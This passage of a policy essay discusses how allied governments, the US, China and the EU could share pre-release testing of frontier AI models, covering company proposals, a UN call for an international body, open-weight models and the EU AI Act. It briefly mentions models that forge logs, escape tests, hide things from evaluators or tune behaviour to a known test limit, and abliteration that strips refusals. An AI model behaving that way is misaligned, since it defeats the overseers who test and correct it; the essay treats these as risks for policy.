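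OpenAI's version would produce useful evidence in the release case, because British and European officials could read CAISI's published findings. CAISI would issue no verdict on release, so those officials wouldn't have to explain reaching a different one. But OpenAI would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a legal deadline, so on 1 April those officials could face a lawful American release with no findings from CAISI. Under Microsoft's version, the US government could block the release, and foreign customers would depend on a decision their governments had no part in.

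*Brad Smith* (Stan, 2026) reports Smith's complaint in July that the US government was regulating AI without transparent rules, after it acted abruptly against Anthropic and OpenAI. Without such rules, a developer could pass every test in March and still be ordered in April not to supply the model abroad. A law listing the grounds for such an order would make any agreement with allies more dependable.

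Companies have an interest in common tests. Microsoft has agreements in both Washington and London, so it would save money if one test satisfied both. That doesn't make the proposals wrong, and some parts would be expensive for the companies behind them. Microsoft runs one of the largest cloud businesses, and its own plan would require cloud providers to check who their customers are.

The details deserve more suspicion. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks, which would remove stricter state rules. It also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that haven't had a "recognized" evaluation, which would hurt rivals that hadn't arranged one. It doesn't specify whether a British test would count.

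A law is more durable than a pledge because a company can't withdraw from it and a legislature has to repeal it in public. But a specific test written into a statute may be obsolete within a year, so legislators would do better to require the current version of a common standard and let evaluators update it.

### An international body

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, a group of leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

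The Call launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya and Singapore. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why press counts differ. Five of the Network's ten members took part, counting the Commission for the EU.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the Call, as Stanciuc (2026) noted the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories therefore had little direct authority over the companies that build the most capable models. At the UN that week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's institute. Britain's position is less clear. Its prime minister said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, and Britain signed the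 Paris Declaration seven weeks after the Call.

The heads of the two leading American developers support parts of the idea. Xinhua reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, speaking at the Security Council that week, proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, along with global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. OpenAI would build on the existing network of institutes, which could eventually help governments check whether agreed safeguards are in place. Neither company has offered to let an international body stop a release.

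The three functions in the Call differ a lot in difficulty. Setting standards requires experts and patience. Convening states requires an agreed threshold and someone willing to report that a model has crossed it. Verification is the hardest, because someone has to examine the model or the people who tested it.

If the body tested models itself, it would add nothing to the release case that UK AISI couldn't, and it would need the same American permission. It might do better to copy the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits countries' aviation regulators and leaves them to certify aircraft. The AI body could audit CAISI, UK AISI and the European AI Office while they tested an open-weight model. London and Brussels would then have an independent reason to trust CAISI's 40 per cent figure, and the unreleased model would never leave the United States.

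Either kind would take years. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in July 1957. The length of cyber tasks models can complete would double about nine times over a period that long, at the rate UK AISI estimated in February. A body could hardly last without the United States, so the most realistic first step is the power to convene governments. Convening them requires no access to models, and a government that refused to attend would at least have to do so openly.

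### What allies can achieve without China

An agreement among allies would cover most of the leading closed models, because American companies build them, but it would not give anyone early access to Chinese models. Allies can already test Chinese open-weight models together from the day of release, without having to protect an unreleased model. It is odd that the Network hasn't done more of this testing, since it would also give members regular practice at working together.

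The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about testing. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents when they met at the White House in September. Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance a new dialogue on "superintelligence", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

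Under these plans, the two governments would exchange information and perhaps methods, the two lowest rungs of the ladder, but not results. Even this is more than one might expect from states that accuse each other of hacking.

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from GCSP, a Geneva security institute, argues that the big powers already worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. It cites testing requirements at Shanghai AI Lab and the American order. The article is right that officials use similar lists, but not every shared concern is a good subject for joint tests.

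Cyber is probably the worst of the four to start with. A realistic hacking test reveals what its designers know how to attack, so each government would learn about the other's methods. Manipulation isn't much better, because Chinese regulators treat political speech as a danger to control, and a common test would need a definition of harmful persuasion that democratic governments could also accept.

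Cooperation on loss of control looks more promising, since neither government gains from a model that forges its logs or escapes from a test. Experts could compare ways of sealing a test environment and spotting a model that is hiding something, without revealing much about weapons. The incidents of 2026 give them a practical reason to do so. Better methods of control might also help a rival deploy AI faster, for example in its armed forces. Biological weapons fall somewhere in between. Governments could compare how they check a model's safeguards, but would have to keep the most dangerous questions to themselves.

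The GCSP article also supports a common threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 training operations. This would be easy to write into an agreement but would miss many models, since Epoch AI estimates that very few had passed even 10^26 by May 2026.

### Models that nobody can recall

A closed model stays on its developer's computers, so the developer can delay, restrict or withdraw it. None of this works for an open-weight model once people have copied it. Users can also remove its safeguards, for example through abliteration, which alters the model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. In the Paris Declaration, the developers only "acknowledge the risk" of this.

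Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, though not by much. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The two figures cover different groups of models, and both predate the strongest models of 2026. They also rest on general benchmarks, so the lag in long hacking operations could be quite different.

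At UK AISI's estimated rate of progress, a closed model with a three-month lead over its open rival could complete cyber tasks about 1.6 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. A dangerous ability found in a closed model may therefore be freely available within a year.

Testing among allies can't prevent that, but it can give defenders a warning. In the release case, CAISI reports on 22 March, ten days before launch. If an equally capable open-weight model appears three to seven months after the launch, defenders have roughly 100 to 220 days from the report to patch their systems. Foreign hospitals get all of that time only if their governments receive the report on 22 March. If the US government doesn't share it, they may lose weeks or months. This is a better argument for sharing evidence quickly than the hope of containing the capability.

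Constantin reports that Microsoft would exempt open-weight models from government testing to spare smaller developers rules they couldn't meet. The August framework apparently leaves these models out too. The exemption is reasonable while open-weight models trail the frontier, because evaluators have already seen the same abilities in closed models, but it would be a mistake if an open-weight model took the lead in some dangerous skill. Governments could write the exemption to lapse when a developer's own tests show that its model is more dangerous than anything already available to download, though they couldn't enforce this on a Chinese company that chose to publish anyway.

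### Would everyone end up with the weakest standard?

Critics of harmonisation fear that governments can agree only on what the least demanding member will accept, and there is some evidence for this. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the Call and the Paris Declaration. In the September text, they asked for mandatory testing before release. In the November text, which companies also signed, developers promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The later text is clearly softer on testing, though it is more specific on other points, such as a repository and ways to shut a model down.

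The danger is greatest when an agreement sets a ceiling on what its members may ask for, as a US federal law that overrode state laws would. It is smaller when governments agree only on what a report must contain, because they can then design the report for the strictest reader.

If one government wants a model's hacking test results at 10 million tokens and another wants them at 100 million, the evaluator could run the test to 100 million and record the score at both points. Each government would then apply its own threshold. This works provided the model doesn't adjust its token use to a known limit. A compromise at 10 million would miss abilities that appear only with more tokens.

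If every member adds its favourite test, the common report becomes as burdensome as the separate reports it was meant to replace. It would need a short required core and optional additions, which each government would have to justify. Governments would also have to keep the right to run their own tests.

### Can a voluntary arrangement satisfy European law?

No agreement between testing institutes can exempt a developer from the EU's AI Act. The developer in the release case would still have to assess the risks of manipulation and loss of control, however good CAISI's cyber report was. The Commission could still demand its own evaluation, and a promise by officials not to do so could not override the law.

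The EU would need a formal agreement and probably new legislation to accept foreign verdicts automatically. Article 39 of the Act provides a precedent, though it doesn't cover frontier models. It lets testing bodies from outside the EU certify some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric ones, if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent requirements.

Accepting foreign evidence is much easier, because the Act doesn't require a European evaluator. Article 56 also requires the AI Office to take account of international approaches when it helps draw up codes of practice. A developer could therefore submit CAISI's results for the risks they cover and commission tests only for the rest.

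The more serious difficulty is that evidence a company voluntarily gives CAISI could help the European Commission fine it. A developer that expects this may share less, and American officials, whose job includes opposing burdensome foreign regulation, may not want their reports used that way. The Commission could reduce the fear by treating early and complete disclosure as a reason for a lower fine, though it couldn't promise to ignore a serious danger.

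The EU AI Act can also help the voluntary partnerships. It requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, so the evidence must exist even if a company is unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. Britain or Canada could ask a developer for a copy of what it sends to Brussels, and most developers would find that less work than another round of testing.
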